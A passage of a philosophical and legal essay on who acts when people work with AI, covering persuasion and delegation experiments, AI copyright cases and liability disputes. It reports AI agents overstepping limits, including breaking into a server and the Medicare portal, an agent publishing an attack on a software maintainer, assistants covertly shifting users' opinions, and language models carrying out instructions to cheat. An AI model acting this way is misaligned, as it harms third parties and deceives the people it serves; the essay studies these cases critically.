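In a conversation, the only question may be who is steering, since there may be no finished text to divide. Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026), in *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, had 22 adults chat for about a month with "Day", a companion built on a language model. Participants exchanged 168 messages with it on average. Day had instructions to follow one of two strategies, which the researchers revealed to participants only in interviews afterwards. Under one, it kept digging into a subject even when the person tried to deflect it. Under the other, it was to "get bored" and change the subject.

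They sorted what happened by who was exercising agency (the human, the AI or both together) and by what that agency consisted of:

| Dimension | What it covers | An example from a chat |
|---|---|---|
| Intention | Forming a goal or plan | A person decides to talk about her job |
| Execution | Carrying it out | Day asks a question about the job |
| Adaptation | Adjusting to the response | She gives shorter answers, and Day tries another angle |
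| Delimitation | Setting limits | She refuses to discuss her boss, or ends the chat |

The dimensions come from Yun and colleagues, but the examples are invented. They conclude that the human and the AI negotiated control turn by turn, and that it belonged to neither. Participants felt pushed by the persistent strategy and took the sudden changes of subject as the AI deliberately taking over. One said that Day had "a mind of its own".

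The grid describes shifts in control better than a single percentage would. But it records how people perceived agency, and the researchers had instructed Day to get bored. What looked like Day's own initiative was therefore partly theirs, and participants couldn't have learned this from the chat. Functionalists can still say that Day pursued a goal, even though someone else had set it. Learning about the instructions made some participants feel more in control and spoiled the experience for others. The study had only 22 participants, mostly in their twenties and recruited through personal contacts, so it can't show how common either reaction is.

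### Writing with a slanted assistant

A person could know exactly which words came from the machine and still not know how it had affected her opinions. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone. The others, whenever they paused, saw grey suggestions from a version of GPT-3 that had hidden instructions to argue for one side.

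Participants whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely to argue that it is good as those who wrote alone, and an assistant critical of social media had a similar effect in the other direction. The effect was larger among people who finished quickly, so laziness explains part of it. But it persisted among those who took four to six minutes, and participants wrote 63 per cent of their sentences without accepting any suggested words. In a survey afterwards, 45 per cent of those with the favourable assistant said social media is good for society, compared with 35 per cent of those who wrote alone.

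Even when the suggestions contradicted their own views, more than half of participants called them balanced and reasonable, and only about 20 per cent thought the assistant had affected their argument. This is weaker evidence than it seems that people fail to notice the assistant's influence. A gap of ten percentage points between groups is compatible with most participants not having changed their minds, and those participants would be right to say so. Jakesch and colleagues also did not ask for opinions before the task, so they could not identify whose opinions had changed.

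*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, by Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, reports two experiments with 2,582 people. According to a Brazilian news report, Folhapress' *Em teste, sugestões de IA em texto influenciam opinião de autores* (2026), one concerned standardised tests in schools. The other covered the death penalty, votes for convicted criminals, genetically modified crops and fracking, and it recorded participants' opinions before they wrote, which had been missing, as well as after. Opinions moved towards the assistant's side. An earlier version of the paper, *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, adds that most participants were unaware of this.

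It is unclear how much this matters outside an experiment. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) randomly gave some of 3,160 people a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, their attitudes had shifted by 0.034 standard deviations, or about one percentage point on a yes-or-no question. A single openly persuasive conversation shifted attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

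Kalla's result is the best available reason not to exaggerate hidden influence, but it doesn't refute the writing experiments. A chatbot user reads an argument, but someone writing with an AI assistant may publish it in her own name, and stating a view can make people more inclined to hold it. A chatbot can also affect opinions on a subject only if it comes up in the chat, while an assistant in a word processor is present for every sentence written about it. A field experiment on writing that measured opinions weeks later would show which of these differences matters.

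AI editing can also change what a writer's text says. *AI-powered social media can subtly manipulate opinion at scale, new study finds*, a news release from the Oxford Internet Institute, describes a study in which language models rewrote posts on contested topics. Even when instructed to preserve the meaning, the models shifted the posts, for instance towards gun control and away from the death penalty. Abdulhai and colleagues found that models altered the meaning of essays even when asked only to correct the grammar. A writer who approves such an edit after a quick look has in a sense endorsed the new wording, but she may think it still says what she wrote.

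Unnoticed influence creates a problem for endorsement that better records can't solve. If the assistant has shifted the writer's opinion, she can sincerely approve its next suggestion because it matches what she now thinks. Her approval is therefore poor evidence of where the opinion came from. She is a little like Mele's Beth, who also approves of her new values, though nobody compelled the writer and she can change her mind again. The assistant's influence doesn't by itself show that the sentence isn't hers, since books and friends also shift people's opinions unnoticed.

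The experiments also bear on the relational view. No participant could point to the line between their own opinion and the assistant's influence, but researchers could measure the average influence by comparing randomly assigned groups. The difference between the groups existed before anyone looked for it, as did the man inside the Mechanical Turk, even if Barad could call the experiment another apparatus that makes a cut.

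### Judging faces after the machine

A sharper test is to look at what people do before the machine answers. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) showed people groups of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether each group looked more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the groups were sadder. The first 50 participants answered "more sad" 53 per cent of the time. An image-recognition program trained on their answers said "more sad" 65 per cent of the time, because it could better predict their noisy answers by favouring the one they gave slightly more often.

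New participants then judged the faces, saw the program's answer and could change their own. When the two answers differed, they switched about a third of the time. More importantly, their first answers drifted from 49.9 per cent "more sad" before they saw any of the program's answers to 61.4 per cent in the last block of trials. They could not have been copying, because they gave each first answer before seeing the program's answer for that face. People who saw other humans' answers instead showed no such drift.

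Part of the effect came from the label "AI". Participants' bias grew less when they believed the program was a person. It grew more when they believed human answers came from an AI than when those answers were labelled as human. In another experiment, 120 people estimated how many dots on a screen were moving to the right. A biased program made their estimates more biased about as much as an accurate one made them more accurate, but participants thought the accurate program had influenced them more.

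*Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* reports that such errors remained after the AI's advice was removed. In its simulated medical task, people classified images of tissue with a faulty AI's advice and then without it. These tasks are narrow, and judging the mood of briefly shown faces is very different from forming a political opinion. Still, they make it hard to measure a person's share by taking the machine away, since some of what she then does alone may be what she learned from it. An enactivist can accept this without calling the machine an agent, because a bad map also leaves its user with false beliefs after she puts it away.

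### Cheating by setting a goal

In the third kind of experiment, nobody needs to be mistaken about anything. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, paid people according to the die rolls they reported, one cent for a one and up to six cents for a six. Everyone saw the same ten rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest person earned 35 cents and a thorough cheat 60. Of 597 participants, some reported the rolls themselves, and the rest passed the job to a simple program in one of three ways:

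| Who or what reported | What the participant did | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Entered each roll | About 95% |
| A program with rules | Chose what it should report for each number | About 75% |
| A program with training examples | Picked one of three sets of past reports | About 50% |
| A program with a goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

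In a study of 801 people who could choose whether to delegate, the figures for those who did were almost the same. The lowest figure may overstate dishonesty, because only the accuracy end of the dial counted as honest, and someone who set it one notch away may have seen this as a compromise more than a lie. But the training examples offered only one middle option, compared with the dial's five, and honesty among people who used them was still far lower than when people reported for themselves.

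Köbis and colleagues think a vague instruction makes cheating feel less wrong because people don't have to spell out the lie. This fits Anscombe's point about descriptions, since a participant who turned the dial to profit was intentionally maximising profit but could avoid thinking of it as reporting a six when the die showed a two. Bird, by contrast, says he did not foresee that his goal would deprive anyone of a place, while the participants could easily have worked out what maximum profit required.

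When 390 other participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, about a quarter asked for some cheating, and there was no good evidence that they asked machines for it more than they asked people. In a version with a tax on earnings, participants asked machines for slightly more cheating. Human and machine agents differed more in how often they complied. Human agents carried out roughly 25 to 40 per cent of the instructions to cheat fully, even though refusing cost them money, while language models carried out about 60 to 95 per cent. Those models are now old, and newer ones may behave differently. The effect of the dial came from people's choices, so it doesn't depend on the models.

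Delegation can also make people behave better. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports this effect in a game where a group suffers a loss unless its members together contribute enough. One possible explanation is that deciding in advance for a whole game encourages people to think about the group. People can be tempted to behave worse when they delegate to humans, too. The same paper describes an earlier experiment in which people who could choose a human to divide money for them tended to pick whoever would give away the least.

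These results challenge the idea that a tool simply carries out a purpose its user already had. Many of the participants who cheated through the dial would presumably have reported honestly by hand, so the means of acting affected what they set out to do. Latour's account of the man and the gun predicts this rather well. It fits the dial better than the gym booking, because with the dial people's own goals seem to have changed. The results don't show whether the program is an agent, since people might also feel less guilty about setting a trap than about striking a blow.

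### How to test for endorsement

None of these experiments distinguishes endorsing a suggestion from letting it through. Asking people afterwards for their reasons would not distinguish them either. Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, gave 160 people a survey about moral questions on a trick clipboard that reversed two of the statements they had rated. When participants went back over their answers, 69 per cent accepted at least one reversed statement, and many argued for the opposite of what they had first said. A fluent defence of the bakery sentence would therefore be weak evidence that the writer had meant it.

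A better test would look at what makes people accept a suggestion. Researchers could record writers' opinions and memories of their home towns a month in advance, and then give them an assistant whose suggestions fit those records only half the time. They could also vary the effort. Some suggestions would stay in the text unless the writer deleted them, and others would disappear unless she pressed a key. With invented figures, two writers might keep these proportions:

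| Suggestion | Writer who endorses | Writer who merely accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Fits, and stays unless deleted | 80% | 80% |
| Fits, but needs a key press | 75% | 40% |
| Doesn't fit, and stays unless deleted | 10% | 75% |
| Doesn't fit, and needs a key press | 8% | 35% |

Both keep the same number of fitting suggestions when keeping them takes no effort, so a log of those cases alone would not distinguish the two writers. One writer responds to what the sentence says, and the other to how easy it is to keep. Recording opinions in advance matters because the suggestions might change them. Another group should read the same suggestions without being able to accept any. If that group later agreed with the sentences just as much, agreement among the people who accepted them would be a result of reading them and not a sign of endorsement.

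The design would be unfair to a writer who accepts a sentence because it shows her something new, as a rhyming dictionary may show a poet a word. That sentence would match nothing in the earlier record. Researchers could allow for this by including surprising suggestions, some that are true of her town and some that she knows are false. A writer who is open to surprises but means what she publishes might keep the line saying the bakery has closed, but would reject it if she knew the bakery was still open.

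## Whether anyone can be held to account without finding the boundary

Psychologists can run more experiments to find out whether the writer really meant the line about the bakery, but a registrar with an application or a judge with an injured claimant has to reach a decision without doing so. American copyright law is meant to divide the work, so that a person gets rights over what she made and nobody gets rights over the rest. Liability law determines who must put a harm right, and courts can often decide that without working out where the person's part ended and the machine's began.

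### A picture with no human author

In 2018 the computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied to register copyright in *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, a picture of train tracks leading into a tunnel, and named his AI system, the Creativity Machine, as the author. According to PetaPixel's *Supreme Court Declines to Hear AI Image Copyright Case* (2026), the US Copyright Office refused in 2019 and again in 2022. A federal judge upheld the refusal in 2023, an appeals court agreed in 2025, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026.

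In *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, the appeals court relied on the wording of the Copyright Act more than on any theory of machines. Under the Act, copyright generally lasts for the author's life plus seventy years, and some rights pass to the author's widow, widower or children. These rules make little sense for something that can't die or marry. A functionalist could accept this reasoning and still think the Creativity Machine acted when it made the picture.

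The case was also unusually simple because Thaler claimed none of the authorship for himself. The Decoder's *Supreme Court AI copyright decision sounds sweeping but actually settles very little* points out that the case leaves open how much a person has to contribute when she uses AI as a tool. Most people who work with these systems would need an answer to that question.

### What a prompt contributes

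Copyright protects expression but not ideas. Anyone may write about a town that declines unnoticed, but they may not copy another writer's essay about it. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 2* (2025) applies this distinction to prompts. It concludes that with the technology then available, a prompt by itself conveys ideas, and the system determines how they are expressed.

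The Office tested this by asking Google's Gemini for a cat in glasses and a robe, reading the Sunday newspaper and smoking a pipe. The prompt included a long list of instructions about lighting and style. Gemini produced a cat with glasses and a pipe but left out the detailed woodwork. It also filled in everything the prompt hadn't mentioned, such as the cat's breed and pose, and added a human hand holding the newspaper. When officials entered the same prompt again, they got a very different cat.

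The Copyright Office also holds that revising the prompt doesn't make someone an author, because each attempt leaves the result to chance again and copyright doesn't reward effort. Some respondents to its consultation argued that a user becomes the author by deciding that a result is what she wanted. The law professor Daniel Gervais replied that someone who goes into a gallery wanting a picture of an elephant at sunset, and finds one, has not painted it.

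Gervais's comparison is convincing for a single choice among finished works, but less so when someone uses each result to decide what to ask for next, because rejecting a picture in a gallery doesn't lead to a new one.

### Allen's 624 prompts

Jason Allen's case tests this. In 2022 he used the image generator Midjourney to make *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which won a state art competition. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives its side of the dispute. Allen told the Office that he had entered prompts at least 624 times, picked one of the results, corrected flaws in Photoshop and enlarged the image. He refused to disclose the prompts because doing so might be like explaining a magic trick.

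The Office was willing to consider registering Allen's own changes if he excluded the part that Midjourney had generated. He wanted copyright in the whole image, so the Office refused. Allen sued, and according to the Artificial Inventor Project's *Allen v Perlmutter*, he asked for judgment without a trial in August 2025. The Office made the same request in January 2026. *Can Humans Claim Authorship Of AI-Assisted Artwork?* (Myers, 2026) describes the case as still pending. The Office argues that even if Allen wins, the court could only tell it to reconsider, not order it to register the picture.

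Allen compares himself to a photographer. In 1884 the Supreme Court held that Napoleon Sarony was the author of a portrait of Oscar Wilde, although a camera had recorded it. The Copyright Office answers that Sarony had posed Wilde, chosen the costume and draperies, and arranged the light. Allen described choosing a subject, style, tone and composition, but he didn't claim to have specified how many people would appear or where the light would come from.

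He also relies on a 1951 case about engravings of old paintings. The judges remarked that if a clap of thunder made a copyist's hand slip, he could adopt the resulting variation as his own. The Office replies that the slip would still have come from the copyist, whereas Midjourney generated Allen's entire image. This seems a fair reading, because accepting an accident in one's own work differs from accepting someone else's work, even if one is equally pleased with the result.

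The Office's account of control is more open to doubt. It says that nothing in the record shows that Allen's first 623 prompts influenced how Midjourney processed the last one, and that at each stage he could only take an image or try again. But it also describes a feature he used that produces four images similar in style and composition to one the user has chosen. A person who uses this feature repeatedly has rough control over the result. The Office says the case doesn't concern newer models that let people edit an image step by step in plain English. It will be harder to argue that users of those models only leave the result to chance.

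Other countries have drawn the line elsewhere. In 2023 the Beijing Internet Court held that a man was the author of an image he had made with the generator Stable Diffusion, because his more than 150 prompts and later adjustments reflected his own choices. A British statute from 1988 covers works that a computer generates without a human author, and it treats whoever made the arrangements necessary for the work as the author, though the U.S. Copyright Office noted that no court had applied this to AI. The British rule shows that a legislature can choose who owns a work without finding the boundary between the human's contribution and the machine's.

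### An illustrated essay, part by part

Suppose the writer turns the essay about her home town into an illustrated booklet. Under the Office's approach, different parts of it would probably have different protection:

| Part of the booklet | Would copyright protect it? | Closest case |
|---|---|---|
| The text she wrote | Yes | *Zarya of the Dawn*, a comic book with Midjourney images |
| Pictures that a program made from her prompts | No | The cat with the newspaper |
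| Her choice and arrangement of the pictures and text | Yes, if it is creative enough | *Zarya of the Dawn* |
| A street map she drew and a program coloured | Her drawing, as far as it is still visible, but not the program's shading | *Rose Enigma*, which began as an ink drawing |
| Her photograph of the square, which a program repainted in the style of Van Gogh | Probably not the new image, though she keeps the rights to her photograph | *Suryast*, which began as a photograph |
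| A shopfront she repainted by hand in one of the pictures | Her changes, if they are creative enough | Allen's edits in Photoshop |

The booklet is therefore only partly protected. A café could print one of the program's pictures on its mugs without asking her, but another publisher would need her permission to reproduce the whole booklet. If the booklet contained only two or three pictures and a caption, even the arrangement would probably be too simple to protect.

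The sentence about the bakery hardly matters to this exercise. Applicants have to disclose AI-generated material only if there is more than a trivial amount of it, and six words in an essay would almost certainly be too few to count. If the writer rejects the bakery and writes about the school instead, her sentence is legally all hers, because the model has at most given her an idea, and copyright doesn't protect ideas.

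This method sorts the parts of a work without weighing them. The Office told Allen that it wanted a brief statement without precise proportions, so the method avoids the choice of baseline that makes a percentage hard to defend. It can also recognise a work that mixes human and AI contributions. PC Gamer's *AI-generated images still can't be copyrighted* reports that in 2025 the creator of the image tool Invoke registered an AI-generated image on the grounds that it contained enough human authorship.

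But the method relies on people's honesty. PC Gamer describes registration as more or less an honour system, because it is hard to prove that a program generated an image. The Office learned how *Zarya of the Dawn* was made only after registering it, and it looked into Allen's picture because the prize had made the news. If an applicant says she drew an image herself and nobody has reason to doubt her, the Office will accept her account of where the boundary lies.

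The boundary also determines only who may copy which words. Suppose the model had suggested "nobody noticed until the baker was arrested", the writer had accepted it, and no baker in the town had ever been arrested. In most legal systems the baker could sue her for publishing a damaging falsehood. She might be unable to claim copyright in those seven words, but that would not be a defence, because she chose to publish them.

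### The airline that blamed its chatbot

Air Canada tried something close to that defence. In 2022 Jake Moffatt, who was booking a flight after a death in the family, asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. According to The Business Times' *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?*, the chatbot told him he could pay the full fare and claim the discount within 90 days. The airline didn't allow this and refused to refund him.

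Moffatt took the airline to a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, which ruled in his favour in 2024. The tribunal said Air Canada was in effect arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot. The airline had not taken reasonable care to make the information accurate, and Moffatt had no reason to check one page against another. The tribunal awarded him about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

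The airline would also have been responsible if a clerk had given Moffatt the wrong answer or somebody had mistyped a page, so the tribunal didn't need to decide whether the chatbot had said anything in the sense that a person does. The ruling is therefore compatible with several of the theories about hybrid agency, but it rejects the argument that a company avoids liability because the machine is separate from it. That argument would fail even if functionalists are right that such a machine is an agent, since employers are also liable for much of what their employees do at work.

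### When the chain is longer

Moffatt's case was easy because one company ran the chatbot, and the chatbot only gave information. An AI agent may involve one company's model, another's tools, a third's servers and a user. A working group convened by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a discussion paper on such cases in May 2026. One of its examples, as recounted in The Business Times, is close to Bird's. A woman tells her AI agent to sign her up at midnight for a class. The server holding her data is down for maintenance, so the agent breaks into it and exposes other people's personal information. According to the agent's record of its reasoning, it would normally have asked her before doing something so serious, but she was asleep and the class might fill up.

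Someone who sues for negligence usually has to show that the other party owed them a duty of care, fell short of it and thereby caused their loss. Each of these is harder to prove when an AI system was involved. The model's developer has never heard of the people whose data leaked. A court asks only whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable, but a break-in to a server is hard to foresee from a request to book a class. The cause might be the user's instruction, a missing safety rule or the model's training, and the victim is unlikely to get the records that would show which.

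In *Quoine v B2C2*, a case in Singapore's courts, a trading program sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate because of a glitch. The judges looked at what the programmer had known and intended when he wrote the program. This worked because the program did only what its code determined. If judges took the same approach with an AI agent, they might find only that its programmer had never considered anything like the action in question.

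A legislature could avoid these difficulties by making one party pay whether or not it was careless. The Business Times objects that a company that had tested its agent thoroughly would be as exposed as one that hadn't, and would lose its reason to test. That seems too strong, because both companies would pay the same for each accident but the careful one should have fewer. A better objection is that the party that pays may not be the one that could have prevented the harm. If only users had to pay, developers would have less reason to make their models safer.

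In the gym booking case, a court might hardly need to find the boundary. The law professor in The Guardian's account considered whoever deployed the agent answerable, and Bird deployed it. If the gym's terms make members responsible for whatever happens through their accounts, the gym could probably suspend him without deciding whether he, the program or both had removed the other member. That member might find it harder to sue, mainly because a place on a waiting list is hard to price.

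### An attack with no known owner

In February 2026 Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the charting software Matplotlib, rejected a code change from an AI agent. The project wanted a human to understand each contribution. The agent responded with a blog post that attacked Shambaugh's character and accused him of prejudice, and it later posted an apology. Someone who claimed to be running the agent eventually came forward anonymously and denied ordering the attack.

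If that denial is true, the boundary in this case is about as clear as it could be, because the program produced the whole text and the person running it neither wrote nor approved any of it. But that didn't help Shambaugh at first, because he didn't know who was running the agent and so had nobody to complain to. A rule requiring every agent to identify a person or company responsible for it would have helped him, regardless of how much agency the program had.

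In the Medicare case, by contrast, everyone now knows which company was responsible for the agent. On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent that was supposed to be researching public spending on healthcare broke into the Australian government's portal for Medicare statistics and reached three other government systems. According to Live Science's *'Autonomy always begins with something a human hands it'*, the portal holds only aggregate figures, and separate systems hold individual claims. The government criticised OpenAI for taking almost three months to tell it. This failure of answerability did not depend on where the boundary lies, because OpenAI could have reported the break-in without first deciding whose act it was.

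Loris Degioanni, who founded the security company Sysdig, told Live Science that much of what people call an agent's autonomy is the agent filling in what humans left unspecified. This is a useful warning to anyone who writes instructions, but it doesn't show that the agent's actions were the humans' own. An employer who asks an assistant to find some statistics also leaves much unspecified, but if the assistant breaks into an office to get them, we don't think the employer committed the burglary.

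The boundary is harder to avoid in criminal law, because many crimes require knowledge or intent. The New York lawyer Joanna Smykowski told Live Science that a company can't escape responsibility by saying its AI acted on its own. That seems right about compensation and carelessness. But if nobody at a company knew that its agent would enter a system without permission, prosecutors may struggle to prove a crime that requires intent. They would have to find a person who intended it, use an offence based on recklessness or negligence, or persuade a legislature to create a new one.

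### Status, attribution and governance

Gervais and his fellow legal scholar John Nay separate three issues that arguments about AI and the law tend to mix up: status, attribution and governance. In the Medicare case, status is whether the agent can have its own rights and duties, attribution is whether the law treats the agent's entry into the portal as OpenAI's, and governance is what OpenAI had to do to control the agent beforehand and to report what had happened afterwards. A government can require prompt reports without settling status or attribution, and a court can attribute the entry to OpenAI while denying the agent any status.

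Fourie, who separates legal from moral agency, takes up the question of status. Neither kind of agency is the same as legal personhood. A newborn baby is a legal person and can own a house, but she can't sign a contract to sell it. Fourie combines legal and moral agency with two further distinctions, between individuals and collectives and between humans and non-humans, which gives eight types. He sorts them by how widely people accept them:

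| Possible agent | Legal agency | Moral agency |
|---|---|---|
| One human | Conventional | Conventional |
| A group of humans, such as a nation | Contested | Contested |
| A non-human collective, such as a company | Conventional | Contested |
| One non-human, such as an AI system | Controversial | Controversial |

The law lets companies sign contracts and holds them liable in lawsuits, even though philosophers still disagree about whether a company can be morally responsible. Fourie thinks legal agency for AI systems may become worth considering where nobody can trace a system's actions to a particular human decision. He presents it as a possible option that would add to, and not replace, the responsibility of developers, owners and deployers.

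It is unclear what this layer would add for someone who has suffered a loss. Winning a case against Bird's program would have been pointless, because the program owned nothing. A legislature could require such systems to have insurance, but it could require their owners to have it instead. Shipping law already has a comparable device, which often lets a claimant sue the ship itself and have it sold to pay the debt. This helps when the owner is hard to find, and it doesn't require anyone to believe that the ship did anything. The same device could be useful if AI systems ever hold their own money, but using it would not show whether they act.

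### Matthias's responsibility gap

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a problem that this kind of legal ingenuity can't solve. It is fair to hold someone responsible for what a machine does only if she knows enough about how it will behave and can control it. With an ordinary machine, the manufacturer or the operator usually meets this condition. But a machine that learns after it leaves the factory may follow rules that nobody wrote and nobody can predict. Then neither the manufacturer nor the operator has enough control to be fairly blamed, and the machine isn't a suitable target for blame. Matthias called this the responsibility gap. He thought society would have to give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of what they do.

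One reply is that people can be responsible for taking a risk even if they can't predict how it will turn out. Someone who lets a tiger loose in a park is still responsible even though she can't predict whom it will attack. Johnson argues this way about programs that keep learning. The argument works well for developers who know that their agents sometimes exceed their instructions, and a company can't claim it had no warning after results like those from Britain's AI Security Institute. Live Science reports that agents took unsanctioned actions in the real world in ten of the institute's 122 cyber-security tests.

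The reply works less well for a user like Bird, who says he gave an agent a harmless errand. It seems wrong to blame him for the removal as we would blame someone who had planned it, even if he should have limited what the program could do. His case may leave a gap in blame but not in answerability, since he could still apologise, report the weakness and try to get the other member's place back. He says he did some of this.

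Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci (2021) accept that there is a problem but divide it into four gaps. It can be unclear who is culpable, who can explain to the person affected what happened, who must account for it to the public, and who has a duty to prevent it next time. Different remedies suit different gaps. Better logs would help someone explain the removal to the other gym member, but they wouldn't make anyone culpable. The gap in the Medicare portal case was in public accountability, and a deadline for reporting break-ins would fill much of it without anyone having to be at fault.

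Another reply starts from people who take responsibility without being at fault. The British philosopher Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. We tell him that he isn't to blame, but we would think it strange if he felt no worse about it than a bystander. The philosopher Trystan Goetze (2022) argues that the people who build computer systems should likewise take responsibility for what their systems do, because they are connected to the outcome in a way that bystanders are not. This is an attractive account of how a decent engineer should behave, but it can't replace liability because it is less help against a company that doesn't want to take responsibility.

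Matthias's argument therefore seems to establish less than he hoped. It shows that there can be harms for which nobody deserves the blame due for intentional wrongdoing, as with many accidents that don't involve computers, but not that nobody can fairly be required to explain, repair or pay for them. The more serious worry is that people may come to value the responsibility gap as an excuse. The delegation experiments suggest that some people cheat more when they can give a program a vague goal, and excusing ignorance would encourage more of them to do so. A duty to find out what an agent is likely to do would weaken that excuse.

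### The nearest human

Responsibility can also fall on someone who doesn't deserve it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) calls such a person a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the human operator of a highly automated system can similarly absorb the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

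One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station. A valve stuck open and cooling water escaped, but a light on the control panel led the operators to think it had closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close the valve. Early accounts emphasised the operators' mistakes, although the panel had misled them about the state of the reactor.

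The death of Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018 involved a system closer to today's AI. An experimental Uber self-driving car hit her as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night. The car's software repeatedly changed its classification of her, and Uber had disabled the car's emergency braking for whenever the computer was driving. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable, but they charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

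Vasquez was partly to blame, since investigators found she had been watching a television programme on her phone. But they also criticised Uber for doing too little to prevent this kind of inattention, which is predictable when someone's job is to watch a machine that nearly always works. Elish's idea can still apply to someone who is partly at fault, as long as her share of the blame is out of proportion to her control.

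To judge whether holding someone liable is fair, it is better to ask what they could have known and done when it would have made a difference than to ask who was nearest. The writer could read the whole sentence about the baker, check whether it was true and delete it before accepting it, so holding her liable for it isn't unfair. Bird learned about the removal only after it was over. A rule that made him pay for everything his agent did, while its developers paid for nothing, would put him in the crumple zone.

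The same test counts against treating human approval as a cure for every problem. Everett Lupton, a lawyer in Virginia, told Live Science that nobody can keep track of every action of an advanced agent, and that companies also need limits on access, detailed logs and automatic stops. If a company asks an employee to approve four hundred actions an hour, it will be easy to find out that she approved the one that caused harm, but her approval won't show that she had any real control over it.

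Copyright and liability law together can also be harsh on users. By the Copyright Office's reasoning, a person who only writes a prompt has too little control over the result to own it, yet she may have to pay damages if she publishes it and it harms someone. The two positions are consistent, because she can decide whether to publish the result even if she can't determine what the program produces. But this reasoning depends on her controlling publication, and she may not control even that when an agent publishes by itself, as in the Matplotlib case.

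### Whether liability tells us whose act it was

Deciding who pays does not seem to settle whose act it was. Suppose the Australian parliament had decided, a week before the gym booking, that suppliers of booking software must compensate anyone who loses a place through a weakness in it. The supplier would then have had to pay instead of Bird. But every message and every command would have been the same, so it is hard to believe that the removal would have become the supplier's act.

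So assigning liability mostly avoids the question of whose act it was. This is often an advantage. Moffatt, for example, got his money without anyone needing a theory of agency. But some rules can't be applied until a question about the act is answered. An employer is vicariously liable for an employee's crash only if the employee was driving carelessly, and a person is guilty of burglary only if he meant to enter.

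Those who think agency is a status that people confer could reject the test. In their view, an act belongs to whoever our practices hold responsible for it, so a deep enough change in the law would change whose act it was. They can point to companies, which sign contracts only because the law counts certain signatures as theirs. A rule does create that act, but the removal of a name from a list would have happened under any rule or none.

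Two kinds of evidence would help settle the matter for the gym booking. The complete log would show what Bird asked for and what the program had registered about the other member before it removed her. Trials on a mock booking system, with different wordings and models, would show whether the removal depended more on his request or on the model's training. But interpreting this evidence would still require a theory of action. If the evidence showed that Bird knew nothing and that the program removed people whenever this helped its user, he would not have done it intentionally by Anscombe's test, a functionalist would say that the program did it, and an enactivist would say that nobody did.

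The answer would matter in practice even if it never changed who had to pay, because it affects what Bird should apologise for. A man whose dog has bitten a child apologises for letting go of the lead, but that apology would be an insult if he had hurt the child himself.
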